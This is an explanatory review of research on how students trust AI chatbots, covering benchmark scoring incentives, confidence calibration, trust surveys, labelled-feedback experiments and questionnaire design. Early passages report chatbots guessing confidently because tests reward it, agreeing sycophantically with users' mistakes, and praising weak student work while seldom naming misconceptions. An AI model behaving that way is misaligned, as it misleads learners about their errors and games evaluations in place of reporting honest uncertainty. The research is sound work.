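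Later training removes many of these errors, and chatbots that search the web can look up the page. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist partly because of how developers compare models. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 percent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while answering "I don't know" scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, as in exams with negative marking, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model would score higher by abstaining. With a penalty of L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

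One of their examples is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on it than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would have had a reason to reject the method.

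The proof about the first stage is solid for the models it describes, which have had no further training. The argument about scoring is a plausible account of incentives, but it doesn't establish how many of a finished chatbot's errors those incentives cause, or explain why a chatbot would approve a mistake it could have identified. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, may explain that better. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, attributes sycophancy to the training that makes models helpful and warns that it is most dangerous when people ask for criticism of their own interpretations. A student who writes "I divided by five, is that right?" is asking for that kind of criticism.

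### What students can infer from the wording

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. For multiple-choice questions, they took the highest probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 gave to any option as the model's confidence. They then showed people the question with the model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A third group of participants judged short trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o in the same way.

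People overestimated how often the models were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The size of the gaps is weak evidence about today's chatbots, because all three models are now old and the researchers chose questions so that the models would be unsure of many of them. The 301 participants were American adults with a median age of 34, and most knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. In that respect they resembled students learning something new. Like the student with the parcels, they had to judge the answer by how the explanation read.

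Tone is an equally poor guide. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared university instructors' feedback with feedback from several language models. On the weakest answers, graded 0 to 2, instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5 percent of their feedback and the models in 5 to 7 percent. The models included praise in 47 to 57 percent of their feedback on those answers, against 22.6 percent for the instructors. Praise from an instructor was therefore a better sign of the quality of the work. Even if every sentence of a model's feedback was accurate, it could leave the student with the same misconception.

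The strongest argument against chatbots concerns their wording, since a spreadsheet's output doesn't suggest understanding, and an instructor's tone gives a student at least some information about how sure the instructor is. But the wording also depends on design, and the models could express doubt that they currently leave out.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is helps only a little. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models, like people, are on average more confident than they are accurate. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that every model it tested was more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer supplied by the user, and that its confidence was a worse guide to accuracy when the answer was presented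 as its own. A student who wants a second opinion might therefore do better to paste the answer into a new conversation as their own than to ask "Are you sure?" in the old one.

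## Whether students trust a chatbot as a tool or as a person

Students who ask a chatbot "Are you sure?", as they might ask a classmate or teacher but not a spreadsheet, may be trusting it partly as they would trust a person. Researchers call this human-like trust, the belief that a technology has the ability, benevolence and integrity that Mayer and colleagues gave as grounds for trusting a colleague. System-like trust is the belief in functionality, helpfulness and reliability that McKnight and colleagues described for ordinary programs.

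Trust in a tool and trust in a person may respond differently to errors. In three experiments described in *Almost Human*, people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, especially when people were more uncertain. A student who thinks of a chatbot as a well-meaning helper may therefore keep trusting it after a run of bad answers that would make them stop trusting a calculator.

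### Why a program can seem like a person

Researchers first asked about human-like and system-like trust in connection with websites. Lankton and McKnight (2008), in *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, suggested that either kind of trust could apply to Facebook, a program people use to deal with each other. Tripp, McKnight and Lankton, in *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, compared Facebook with a recommendation agent and the database program Microsoft Access. They expected human-like trust to matter more for Facebook and system-like trust to matter more for Access.

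Later studies of chatbots start from a 2015 result by Lankton and colleagues, who measured how strongly human-like trust and system-like trust predicted people's opinions of a social network and a database program, and their intentions to use them. The better predictor was the kind of trust that matched how human the technology seemed. In a second study, they found that the two technologies differed in opportunities for social interaction and in social presence, the sense of being in contact with somebody. According to Pitts and Motamedi, other researchers later found that human-like trust mattered more for Airbnb, where people rent rooms from each other, and system-like trust mattered more for mobile banking.

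However, Facebook and Airbnb connect their users with real people. Someone who agrees that Airbnb has integrity may be thinking of an honest host. A chatbot doesn't connect its users with other people, so these studies can't show whether conversation with a program is enough to make human-like trust matter.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules even to computers that give much weaker social cues than a chatbot. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer tutor rated it more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. Other experiments found that people responded well to flattery from computers and applied gender stereotypes to them. Nass summed this up as "computers are social actors". A chatbot that tutors statistics has all the cues he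 had in mind, which were output in words, responses that depend on what the user said before, and a role that people used to fill.

Totally Human's *Treating things like people* lists other explanations for these results that the researchers tried to rule out by experiment: people might secretly believe that computers have feelings, react to an imagined programmer, or do what they think the experimenter wants. The researchers concluded that people automatically use their social skills with computers, even though they know that computers are machines.

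Nass's theory explains students' polite behavior toward chatbots better than their beliefs about them. A student may thank a chatbot out of habit but still deny on a questionnaire that the chatbot is sincere. Surveys of human-like trust measure considered beliefs, so students might not score high on them even if Nass was right.

### The Florida survey

Pitts and Motamedi expected human-like trust to dominate for chatbots. The 229 University of Florida undergraduates in their autumn 2024 survey first watched a short video about ChatGPT, so that they had the same sort of program in mind, and then rated statements from 1 to 5. Each belief had four statements. The averages below come from the paper's figures for the individual statements:

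| Kind of trust | Belief | One of its four statements about a chatbot | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Ability | It "would be a skillful assistant as a learning aid" | 3.6 |
| Human-like | Benevolence | It "would prioritize my learning needs over itself" | 3.3 |
| Human-like | Integrity | It "would keep its commitments" | 3.0 |
| System-like | Functionality | It has "the required features to help me" | 3.8 |
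| System-like | Helpfulness | It "would provide me with helpful guidance" | 3.8 |
| System-like | Reliability | It "would not fail to assist me" | 3.1 |

Students mostly agreed that chatbots are capable, whether the statement came from the human-like or the system-like trust scale, but were lukewarm about whether chatbots are honest or dependable. The high and low ratings therefore don't correspond to the two kinds of trust. Pitts and Motamedi call the gap healthy scepticism. Some of the ratings of three may also come from students who weren't sure how to interpret the statement, since it is hard to say what commitments a chatbot has.

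The researchers then used structural equation modelling to compare how well the two kinds of trust predicted four outcomes. The method combines each student's answers to related statements into one score for human-like trust, one for system-like trust and one for each outcome. It then finds the weighted sum of the two trust scores that best predicts each outcome. Each weight, called a path coefficient, measures how much the predicted outcome changes with one kind of trust when the other stays the same. To estimate how much the coefficients could vary by chance, the researchers recalculated them on 5,000 random samples drawn from their data.

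They had four hypotheses, one for each outcome, and each said that human-like trust would have the larger coefficient. The last two columns show the plain correlations, which ignore the other kind of trust:

| Outcome | Coefficient, human-like | Coefficient, system-like | Correlation, human-like | Correlation, system-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected enjoyment | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.686 | 0.692 |
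| Willingness to depend on a chatbot | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.850 | 0.821 |
| Intention to use one | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.644 | 0.760 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.775 | 0.838 |

Only the hypothesis about willingness to depend was supported. The two kinds of trust predicted enjoyment about equally well, and human-like trust did not significantly predict intention to use. If Lankton and colleagues' rule applies to chatbots, these students saw ChatGPT mostly as a tool. But the survey didn't measure how human a chatbot seemed to them, so it is also possible that they found ChatGPT quite human and the rule doesn't apply to chatbots.

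### Whether the survey found a new kind of trust

The two kinds of trust were hard to tell apart in this group. Students who scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other, with a correlation of 0.823, and this makes the coefficients much more dramatic than the data behind them. With two predictors, the coefficient for human-like trust is

(H − S × 0.823) / (1 − 0.823²)

where H is the outcome's correlation with human-like trust and S is its correlation with system-like trust. For willingness to depend, that gives (0.850 − 0.821 × 0.823) / 0.323, or 0.54. Swapping H and S gives 0.38 for system-like trust. A gap of 0.03 between the correlations has become a gap of 0.16 between the coefficients, because an overlap of this size multiplies every such gap by between five and six.

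Pitts and Motamedi's hypotheses were about whether the two coefficients differed from each other, but they tested whether each differed from zero. Williams's test compares two correlations from the same group of people. Applied to the published correlations, it gives a p-value of about 0.13 for willingness to depend, so the one hypothesis that held may have held by chance. The advantage of system-like trust is better supported, with p below 0.001 for intention to use and about 0.003 for usefulness.

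Even the secure results are partly due to wording. One statement for system-like trust was that a chatbot "would be helpful as a learning aid", and one for usefulness was that it "would be of use to me while I am learning". Students who agreed with the first would probably also agree with the second. The wording also blurs the two kinds of trust, since one of the ability statements on the human-like scale describes the chatbot as a "capable and proficient tool".

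The researchers tested whether their two scales measured separate things by checking whether each scale had more in common with its own statements than with the other scale. The scales failed this test, because the figures for human-like trust (0.733) and system-like trust (0.782) were both below the correlation between the scales (0.823). This failure is less decisive than it looks, because each scale combines three different beliefs, so its twelve statements were bound to vary. If the three beliefs are treated as the parts of each scale, which is also common, the figures rise to about 0.85 and 0.91 and the scales just pass.

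Pitts and Motamedi conclude from the overlap and the uneven coefficients that students' trust in chatbots is a distinct kind, which they call human-AI trust. In their account, people rely on the system's computational intelligence rather than on any intentions it might have, judge the quality of the interaction as well as the output, and are sensitive to uncertainty because the system can be wrong while appearing confident. The researchers leave open whether human-AI trust is a single attitude or two that work together.

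A hybrid of this kind would make the scales overlap, but so would a general liking for chatbots. A student who likes ChatGPT will tend to agree with anything nice about it, including that it keeps its commitments, without having any special kind of trust. Unstable coefficients could explain part of the uneven pattern, as they probably do for willingness to depend. General liking can't easily explain why system-like trust was so much more closely related to intention to use, so the two kinds of trust probably do differ, but that difference is little evidence of a third kind.

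To show that trust in chatbots is a third kind of trust, researchers would need the same students to rate a teacher, a spreadsheet and a chatbot. Pitts and Motamedi had only ratings of chatbots. They point out that the scales stayed separate in earlier studies of Facebook, database software, Airbnb and banking, but those studies had different participants and differently worded statements. Their survey also had no statements about uncertainty, which is supposed to be part of what makes human-AI trust different. "Human-AI trust" is a fair name for a mixture of the two older kinds, but the Florida data don't show that it is more than a mixture.

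### A survey in which the two kinds stayed apart

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust and Willingness to Use GenAI Tools in Higher Education*, surveyed 466 students at Chinese universities who used AI tools at least once a month. Half were on master's courses. The study's two trust scales passed a test of whether they measured different things, as the overlap ratio was below 0.85 for every pair of scales in the study. In Pitts and Motamedi's 2026 paper, the ratio for trust and usefulness was 0.904.

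The likely reason is that they divided the beliefs differently. Their system-like trust covered how capable, reliable and useful the AI was, and their human-like trust covered emotional and ethical confidence in it. This put ability on the system-like side, whereas Pitts and Motamedi had put it on the human-like side. Believing that a chatbot is a skilful assistant is very close to believing that it has the features to help, so moving ability removes much of the overlap between the two kinds of trust. With the beliefs divided this way, students can separate their view of a chatbot's competence from their view of its ethics.

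Students with more system-like trust also tended to have more human-like trust, with a path coefficient of 0.416. The researchers interpret this as rational trust coming first and growing into emotional trust. That may be right, but they surveyed each student only once and assumed the direction of the effect when they built their model. The same correlation would appear if students warmed to a chatbot first and then came to think more highly of its answers.

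Neither kind of trust helped much to predict which students intended to keep using AI for learning. The full model explained 30.5 percent of the variation in that intention. The published effect sizes imply that it would explain about 28 percent without human-like trust, 29 percent without system-like trust, and 19 percent without a measure of whether students had the knowledge and support to use AI. The Florida model had no such measure, so its large coefficient between system-like trust and intention to use may partly reflect whether students knew how to get good results from ChatGPT.

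Students who thought AI was good at open-ended work, such as brainstorming, also had more of both kinds of trust. Thinking it was good at tasks with right answers, such as data analysis, made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that mistakes in tasks with right answers are easier to see and have more serious consequences.

### Who students think wrote the feedback

In surveys about chatbots in general, students have to imagine what they are rating. Other researchers have compared reactions to actual feedback from humans and from AI. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) reviews this work and reports a new experiment.

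Henderson and colleagues asked university students in 2025 about feedback from teachers and from AI. Students generally found both helpful but trusted the teachers' feedback substantially more. According to the abstract, reproduced in Claire Labs' *Comparing GenAI and teacher feedback*, students liked that AI feedback was quick, plentiful and easy to understand, and felt that asking for it was less risky. They worried about its reliability and its knowledge of the subject and context. Student Voice AI's *Students use generative AI for feedback but trust teachers more* rightly notes that the study measured students' perceptions, not the accuracy of the feedback. Glessmer (2025) concludes that AI feedback can't replace a teacher's, partly because learning needs a human connection.

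Students have good reasons to trust their own teacher more than a chatbot, and some have nothing to do with the teacher being human. The teacher set the assignment, knows what the course covered and will probably mark the work. The teacher's feedback may also be better. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024), Er and colleagues gave students on a Java programming course feedback from either an instructor or GPT-4 without saying which, so knowing the source couldn't affect their reactions. Students who got the instructor's feedback found it more useful, and their revised programs improved more.

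To test whether the source of feedback affects trust, researchers can show people the same feedback and change only who it is said to come from. Two groups of researchers did this and got opposite results. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus found that people considered the provider more trustworthy, and especially more expert, when the feedback supposedly came from AI. Abendschein and colleagues found that people rated a supposedly human grader higher on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Vu and colleagues add that such differences did not consistently extend to ratings of the feedback itself, so a student may think less of the grader and still think the comment is right.

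A third approach is to let students rate feedback blind and then tell them who wrote it. Nazaretsky and colleagues did this with real human and AI feedback in a 2026 study. Once students knew the source, they rated the AI feedback lower, especially for genuineness, and considered the human providers more credible. How well they could guess the source beforehand depended on the task.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, repeated the procedure with 91 psychology undergraduates in the United Kingdom and added a third type of feedback, written by teaching assistants and then improved by AI. Students generally found the AI and the mixed feedback more useful and objective than the purely human feedback. After learning the sources, they rated only the AI feedback as less genuine. Their ratings of the mixed feedback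 did not fall, so they apparently objected to the lack of human involvement rather than to the use of AI.

The same study found that students who had used AI in education were better at recognising AI feedback and trusted all three types of feedback more, while students with more general experience of AI found feedback less useful and less credible. Students could therefore react differently to the same label depending on what they had used AI for.

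Labeling feedback as human or computer-generated may matter most when the feedback is praise. In experiments from 2009, Lipnevich and Smith told students that detailed comments on their essays came from either an instructor or a computer, and this made little difference to how well the students did. But some students who believed the comments came from a computer ignored the praise, because they assumed the computer was programmed to praise everyone in the same way. That assumption would be roughly correct for StudyLabs, the Munich platform, whose instructions called for consistently positive language.

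### One tutor under two names

Vu and colleagues changed the stated source of live tutoring, as earlier work had done with written feedback. Their experiment, published in 2026, gave 27 students from introductory programming courses two tutoring sessions by text chat, in which they practised explaining in plain English what short pieces of Python code do. The researchers told the students that one tutor was human and the other was a new AI system, but both were the same researcher, following the same guidelines. To explain the "AI" tutor's slow replies, the researchers said they had delayed them to give students time to think.

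After each session, students rated how far the tutor supported their independence, how competent they felt, how connected they felt to the tutor and how much they enjoyed working with them. The table gives the median scores:

| Scale | Highest possible score | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for independence | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling competent | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
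| Connection with the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Because they made four comparisons, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125 to guard against chance findings, and none of the differences met that threshold. But a group of 27 is small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the interviews are consistent with the largest difference in the table, which was in connection. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could really care about them or connect with them. One objected that the "AI" tutor, which was in fact a person typing, wasn't actually laughing when it wrote "haha."

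Students found more similarity in the teaching. Thirteen remarked that the two tutors' feedback felt alike, and students complained equally often about each tutor's mistakes. Some still explained identical behaviour differently depending on whether the tutor was labelled "AI" or "human". One felt that the "AI" was following set guidelines, which was true of both tutors. When the "AI" accepted a wrong answer, a student said this was to be expected because AI doesn't remember much. When the "human" marked a correct answer wrong, another student said, "It's okay. We humans make mistakes." Both students forgave the error, but only the first took it as a sign of what the tutor would get wrong next time.

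The human label also had drawbacks. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor, which matches the fear of judgement that Pal and colleagues' students described. One of the five didn't want to overwhelm a person with questions but was happy to send an AI several messages at once. Some also saw the pressure as a reason to try harder. Eight students said they were more direct and specific with the "AI", and seven expected a human to understand them with less explanation. Students who spell out each step for an AI may therefore get better help than those who rely on a person to guess what they mean.

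The researchers didn't check how many students believed the story, and several students remarked that the "human" sounded like AI. Such doubts would shrink any difference between the two conditions. The researcher who played both tutors also analysed the interviews and, while tutoring the first ten participants, knew which label each had seen. Most importantly, the questionnaire measured connection and motivation but not whether students trusted what the tutor told them, so the results are much more relevant to benevolence than to reliability.

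### The same model with a university's logo

A name can also belong to an institution. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and employees of a German university that had set up its own chatbot. The university had designed the interface, with its logo and colours, but bought in the models from outside. By default the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT when the survey took place, between March and May 2025. The 116 people who regularly used both rated each of them from 1 to 5:

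| Average rating | University's chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Concern about privacy | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Having noticed false statements | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Taking care over false statements | 4.18 | 4.13 |

All the differences except the last were significant. The difference for privacy has some basis in fact, since the university's system kept conversations out of model training and processed them within the European Union. The difference for false statements is harder to justify. When the researchers asked both systems 50 questions that invite common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. That gap could easily be chance, and the university's chatbot was slightly better at recognising false statements on a different test, but nothing suggests that it made fewer false statements itself.

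People may have noticed fewer errors in the university's chatbot because it warned of possible mistakes only on the login page, while ChatGPT displayed its warning permanently. They also used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. Hannig and colleagues asked them to think only of work and study when answering, which may have been difficult.

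People who trusted the university more also trusted both chatbots more, including ChatGPT, which has no connection with the university. If trust in the university explained the extra trust in its chatbot, the gap between the two chatbots should have been larger for these people, and it wasn't. The pattern looks more like a general readiness to trust, although a sample of 116 could miss a modest effect.

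The result may not carry over to students. The people who used both systems included a smaller share of students and a larger share of staff than the full sample. And among people who regularly used only one, the 70 who used the university's chatbot did not trust it significantly more than the 217 who used ChatGPT trusted ChatGPT.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The AI label lowered ratings of care, goodwill or genuineness in Abendschein and colleagues' experiment and in both of the studies that revealed the source, and results in the tutoring experiment tended in the same direction. Vu and colleagues also cite research outside education in which people found identical messages less supportive when they believed an AI had written them. Hardly anyone thinks the AI cares more than the human, but views on expertise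 are mixed. Participants rated the human as more expert in one study and the AI as more expert in another. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison depends on the task and on whether the human is, for example, a professor or an anonymous grader.

Differences in trust also grow when people can compare sources, as when they rate two chatbots side by side or learn halfway through that a machine wrote the comment they liked. This could be why the trust gap in the German study vanished among people who used only one system. A student using a chatbot at home usually has nothing to compare it with, so experiments that show the same person both labels probably overstate how much the label matters from day to day.

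These opposing effects can cancel out. A 2026 meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues found no significant overall difference between AI and human feedback in students' perceptions or performance, but the studies it combined varied widely. An average near zero would be expected if students find AI less warm but sometimes more objective, and if AI is sometimes better and sometimes worse at the task. The technology's reputation has also changed, so students who heard about a "computer" in 2009 were imagining something very different from students who heard about an "AI" in 2026.

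This evidence suggests that students judge a chatbot's abilities much as they would judge a tool's. They apply the standards they have for people mainly when it praises or encourages them, and many then find that it falls short. This skepticism protects them less than one might hope, because the student with the parcels can be certain that a chatbot doesn't care whether they pass and still take its word for dividing by five.

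## Measuring student trust by questionnaire

Most of what researchers know about students' trust in chatbots comes from questionnaires like the Florida one. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it this way. They follow Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude, and argue that a study which records only behaviour doesn't measure trust. Researchers usually ask people to rate several statements, called items, and combine the ratings into a scale. If they asked only one question, such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?", one careless answer would decide a student's whole score.

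### How researchers build a scale

Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI: Scale Development and Validation for Online Distance Learners*, developed a 21-item scale with students at Anadolu University in Turkey, many of them over 30. They started with 47 statements, some new and some from older questionnaires, and asked 13 experts whether each was essential. For each statement they then calculated a content validity ratio:

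(E − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and E is the number who called the statement essential. The ratio is 1 if all the experts called it essential and 0 if half did. The researchers required a ratio of at least 0.54, or ten votes from the 13 experts. Seventeen statements fell short, including "AI operates in a reliable manner", which got eight votes.

Next, 412 students rated the remaining 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis. This method finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and treats each group as the result of one underlying belief, or factor. A statement's loading measures how closely it follows its factor. The researchers removed seven statements that had weak loadings or didn't clearly belong to one group. They then gave the questionnaire to 307 other students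 for a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the same grouping fits new people, and removed two more. The final scale has five factors:

| Factor | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived justice | 3 | "AI treats everyone equally when generating responses" |
| Benefit and usability | 7 | "I enjoy using AI" |
| Perceived trust | 4 | "I trust the responses generated by AI" |
| Ethics and data privacy | 3 | "AI avoids misusing user data" |
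| Anthropomorphism | 4 | "AI uses human-like humor in its responses" |

Only the four items on perceived trust are directly about whether a student can depend on the output. A student who enjoyed using AI and found it funny would get a fairly high total even without believing any of its output. The perceived trust score alone therefore measures student-AI trust more closely than the total does.

The original list also had four statements about risk, all of which were removed. The experts rejected "AI can be misleading" and "Interacting with AI is risky". Twelve of the 13 experts considered "I am cautious about the potential risks of AI" essential, but the researchers dropped it because students' ratings of it did not correlate significantly with the rest. They dropped the fourth, "AI may lead to unexpected outcomes", because its factor loading was 0.49, just below the minimum of 0.50. Factor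 analysis favours statements whose ratings correlate, and ratings of caution may not correlate with the others, since a student can think highly of a chatbot and still be careful with it. Dropping the four statements made the scale more coherent but left out much of what the definition of student-AI trust means by vulnerability.

Researchers also report a scale's internal consistency, the degree to which ratings of its items agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items with an average correlation of r is roughly

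k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The 21 items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent. With that many items, an average correlation of only about 0.43 between them is enough to produce this value, whereas three items that correlated equally well would have an alpha of just 0.69. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items cover several different beliefs, as they do here.

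The confirmatory test is also a little weaker because the researchers changed the model after seeing the second group's ratings. They removed two items and let three pairs of similar items correlate more than the model would otherwise allow. These changes are common, but they fit the model to that group, so the final version still needs a test on new students.

### Checking a scale against something else

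Researchers test a trust questionnaire by comparing its scores with something outside the questionnaire that should affect trust or be affected by it, because agreement among the items can't show that they measure trust.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the Trust in Automation Scale, the most widely used scale in research on trust in AI. Published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, it asks people to rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system is deceptive". In the first of two studies of the full scale, 270 American adults read about a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. Each system was described as having performed either well or poorly. For example, some people read that they had been happy with the plan the assistant chose for them,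 and others that its plan had poor reception and too little data. For each system, those who read about good performance scored between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations higher than those who read about poor performance, so the scale clearly responds to performance.

When the system had performed well, participants who generally trusted machines also scored higher on trust, but those who generally trusted people did not. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether participants intended to follow the system's recommendations. That result is less impressive because participants rated both their trust and their intention after reading the same short story. One of the intention items was "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is close to what Pitts and Motamedi mean by trust. McGrath and colleagues treat willingness to rely as a consequence of trust, so the two groups would disagree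 about which of these questionnaires measured trust.

Twelve items are too many to repeat after every chatbot reply, so McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version. In two further studies, its scores varied with a system's trustworthiness and predicted participants' intentions much as those from the full scale did. The short version would be more practical for tracking a student's trust through a tutoring session.

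Üstün and colleagues looked for outside evidence in the records of a third group, 118 students. Trust had no significant correlation with average grade (−0.161) or with how often students logged in to the university's learning platform (−0.055). The researchers suggest that trust is therefore a distinct attitude, but acknowledge that missing correlations can't establish this. A questionnaire that measured something other than trust would probably also be unrelated to grades if that thing had no connection to academic performance. With 118 students, the true correlation between trust and grades could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.33 and 0.02. The login result doesn't conflict with studies that connect trust with frequent use of chatbots, because logging in to the platform isn't the same as using AI.

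In *The critical role of trust in adopting AI-powered educational technology for learning*, Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues (2025) used 665 responses from students in eight courses to develop a questionnaire about educational technology in general. They found four factors behind trust in the technology and readiness to adopt it. Students who trusted the technology more also considered it more useful, partly because they felt readier to use AI. Üstün and colleagues borrowed several statements from the questionnaire, including "The recommendations provided by AI constitute a reliable basis for my decision-making".

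Pandey and colleagues' Epistemic Trust in Generative AI for Higher Education Scale (2025) measures trust in AI as a source of knowledge. Zhai's *Generative AI User Experience* (2026) reports that the scale's six dimensions include predictability and transparency, dependability and safety, and the user's own control. Together they account for 70.8 percent of the variation in people's ratings, which is high but shows only that the six factors summarise the items well. The structure may depend on who answers. *The impact of AI service quality on researchers' work wellbeing* used a revised version with nine items and two dimensions, so its scores can't be compared directly with those on the original.

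### Trust and distrust as separate scores

Five of the 12 items on the Trust in Automation Scale express distrust. Its developers found that people who agreed with these five tended to disagree with the other seven, and concluded that trust and distrust were two ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse those ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12.

Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a chatbot and an automated vehicle. A single-factor model fitted their ratings poorly, and the fit became acceptable only with two factors, one for trust and one for distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but still used a single average.

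Averaging trust and distrust items into one score can hide real differences between students. Suppose one student gives every trust item a 6 and every distrust item a 6, because a chatbot is usually excellent but sometimes invents references. Another has hardly used it and gives the trust items a 4 and the distrust items a 3. With the distrust items reverse-scored, their averages are 4.3 and 4.4, but a teacher would want to advise them very differently.

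The two factors may not be two separate attitudes. All the distrust items are negative statements, and people often respond to negative statements somewhat differently whatever the subject, which can produce a second factor by itself. Wording probably doesn't explain everything, though, because "The system is deceptive" means more than the opposite of "The system is reliable". Lyu and colleagues also found two factors among university instructors, and these were negatively correlated. They divided the instructors at the median of each score and described a group with high trust and high distrust. Some people will fall into that group whenever two scores are less than perfectly correlated, so its existence is weak evidence for two attitudes. Reporting both scores is still sensible, because other researchers can combine them later but can't separate a published average.

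*The impact of teachers’ innovative teaching behaviors on vocational college students’ learning* used a 12-item Chinese version of a trust in automation scale and treated higher scores as more trust. Researchers often change the wording of trust scales but rarely check whether the new version still works. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the items, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence".

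### Which parts of the definition the items cover

Student trust in AI requires willingness to rely on it, uncertainty and something to lose. Two further surveys have items that come closer to some of these conditions. Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan six statements adapted from a trust questionnaire by Moritz Körber. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* asked students in Poland and the United Kingdom about entrusting AI with tasks such as financial transactions.

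| Instrument | Willingness to rely | Uncertainty | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-learner scale | Indirectly: AI as a basis for decisions | No | Privacy |
| Items borrowed from Nazaretsky and colleagues | Indirectly: AI as a basis for decisions | Indirectly: unclear data and decisions | Privacy |
| Epistemic trust scale (six dimensions) | No separate dimension | Indirectly: predictability | Indirectly: safety |
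| Trust in Automation Scale, full or short | No | No | Harm, in one item of the full scale |
| Alkhamees and colleagues' six items | Indirectly: believing output | Yes: believing it when uncertain | No |
| Polish and British survey | Yes: entrusting tasks to AI | No | Health care, money, work duties |

These instruments measure uncertainty less often than the other conditions, and only one item names it directly. Possible losses appear more often, but they are mostly losses of privacy, money or safety. No item in the table covers the loss of marks or learning, which is what a student asking about variance risks. For willingness, the willingness-to-depend scale in Pitts and Motamedi's survey is a better match than most of these.

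Uncertainty and vulnerability are features of a situation, so researchers can describe the situation before asking about trust, instead of putting every condition into the questionnaire's items. McGrath and colleagues did this with stories about phone plans, after checking in a pilot study that people saw some risk in them. Asking students to rate "AI" in general is a problem because each has to imagine a situation. One might picture a graded assignment, and another a list of ideas for a birthday party. A clearer item for a statistics class would be "If I could not check a chatbot's answer before handing in graded work, I would still use it."

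Researchers also disagree about what to call the results. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents a scale for perceived trustworthiness, which is a judgement about a language model, but recommends using it to monitor changes in users' trust. The two can differ, because a student may judge a model trustworthy and still be unwilling to rely on it for graded work.

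### How much students say they trust chatbots

Alkhamees and colleagues collected their answers in class in autumn 2025. Of the 202 students with valid responses, 198 had used AI tools, and those 198 rated the six statements from 1 to 5. Their average was 3.11, just above the middle of the scale:

| Statement, in brief | Average | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I know what the system will do next time | 3.46 | 61% |
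| I prefer using AI | 3.41 | 54% |
| Overall, I trust the system | 3.15 | 42% |
| Its output is as good as a competent person's | 3.12 | 46% |
| I trust its output | 2.79 | 29% |
| I believe its output when uncertain | 2.72 | 27% |

Students agreed least with the item closest to the uncertainty clause in the definition. More of them agreed that they trusted the system overall (42 percent) than that they trusted its output (29 percent). Researchers who used only one of these statements could report either figure as the share of students who "trust AI", so such figures mean little without the exact wording.

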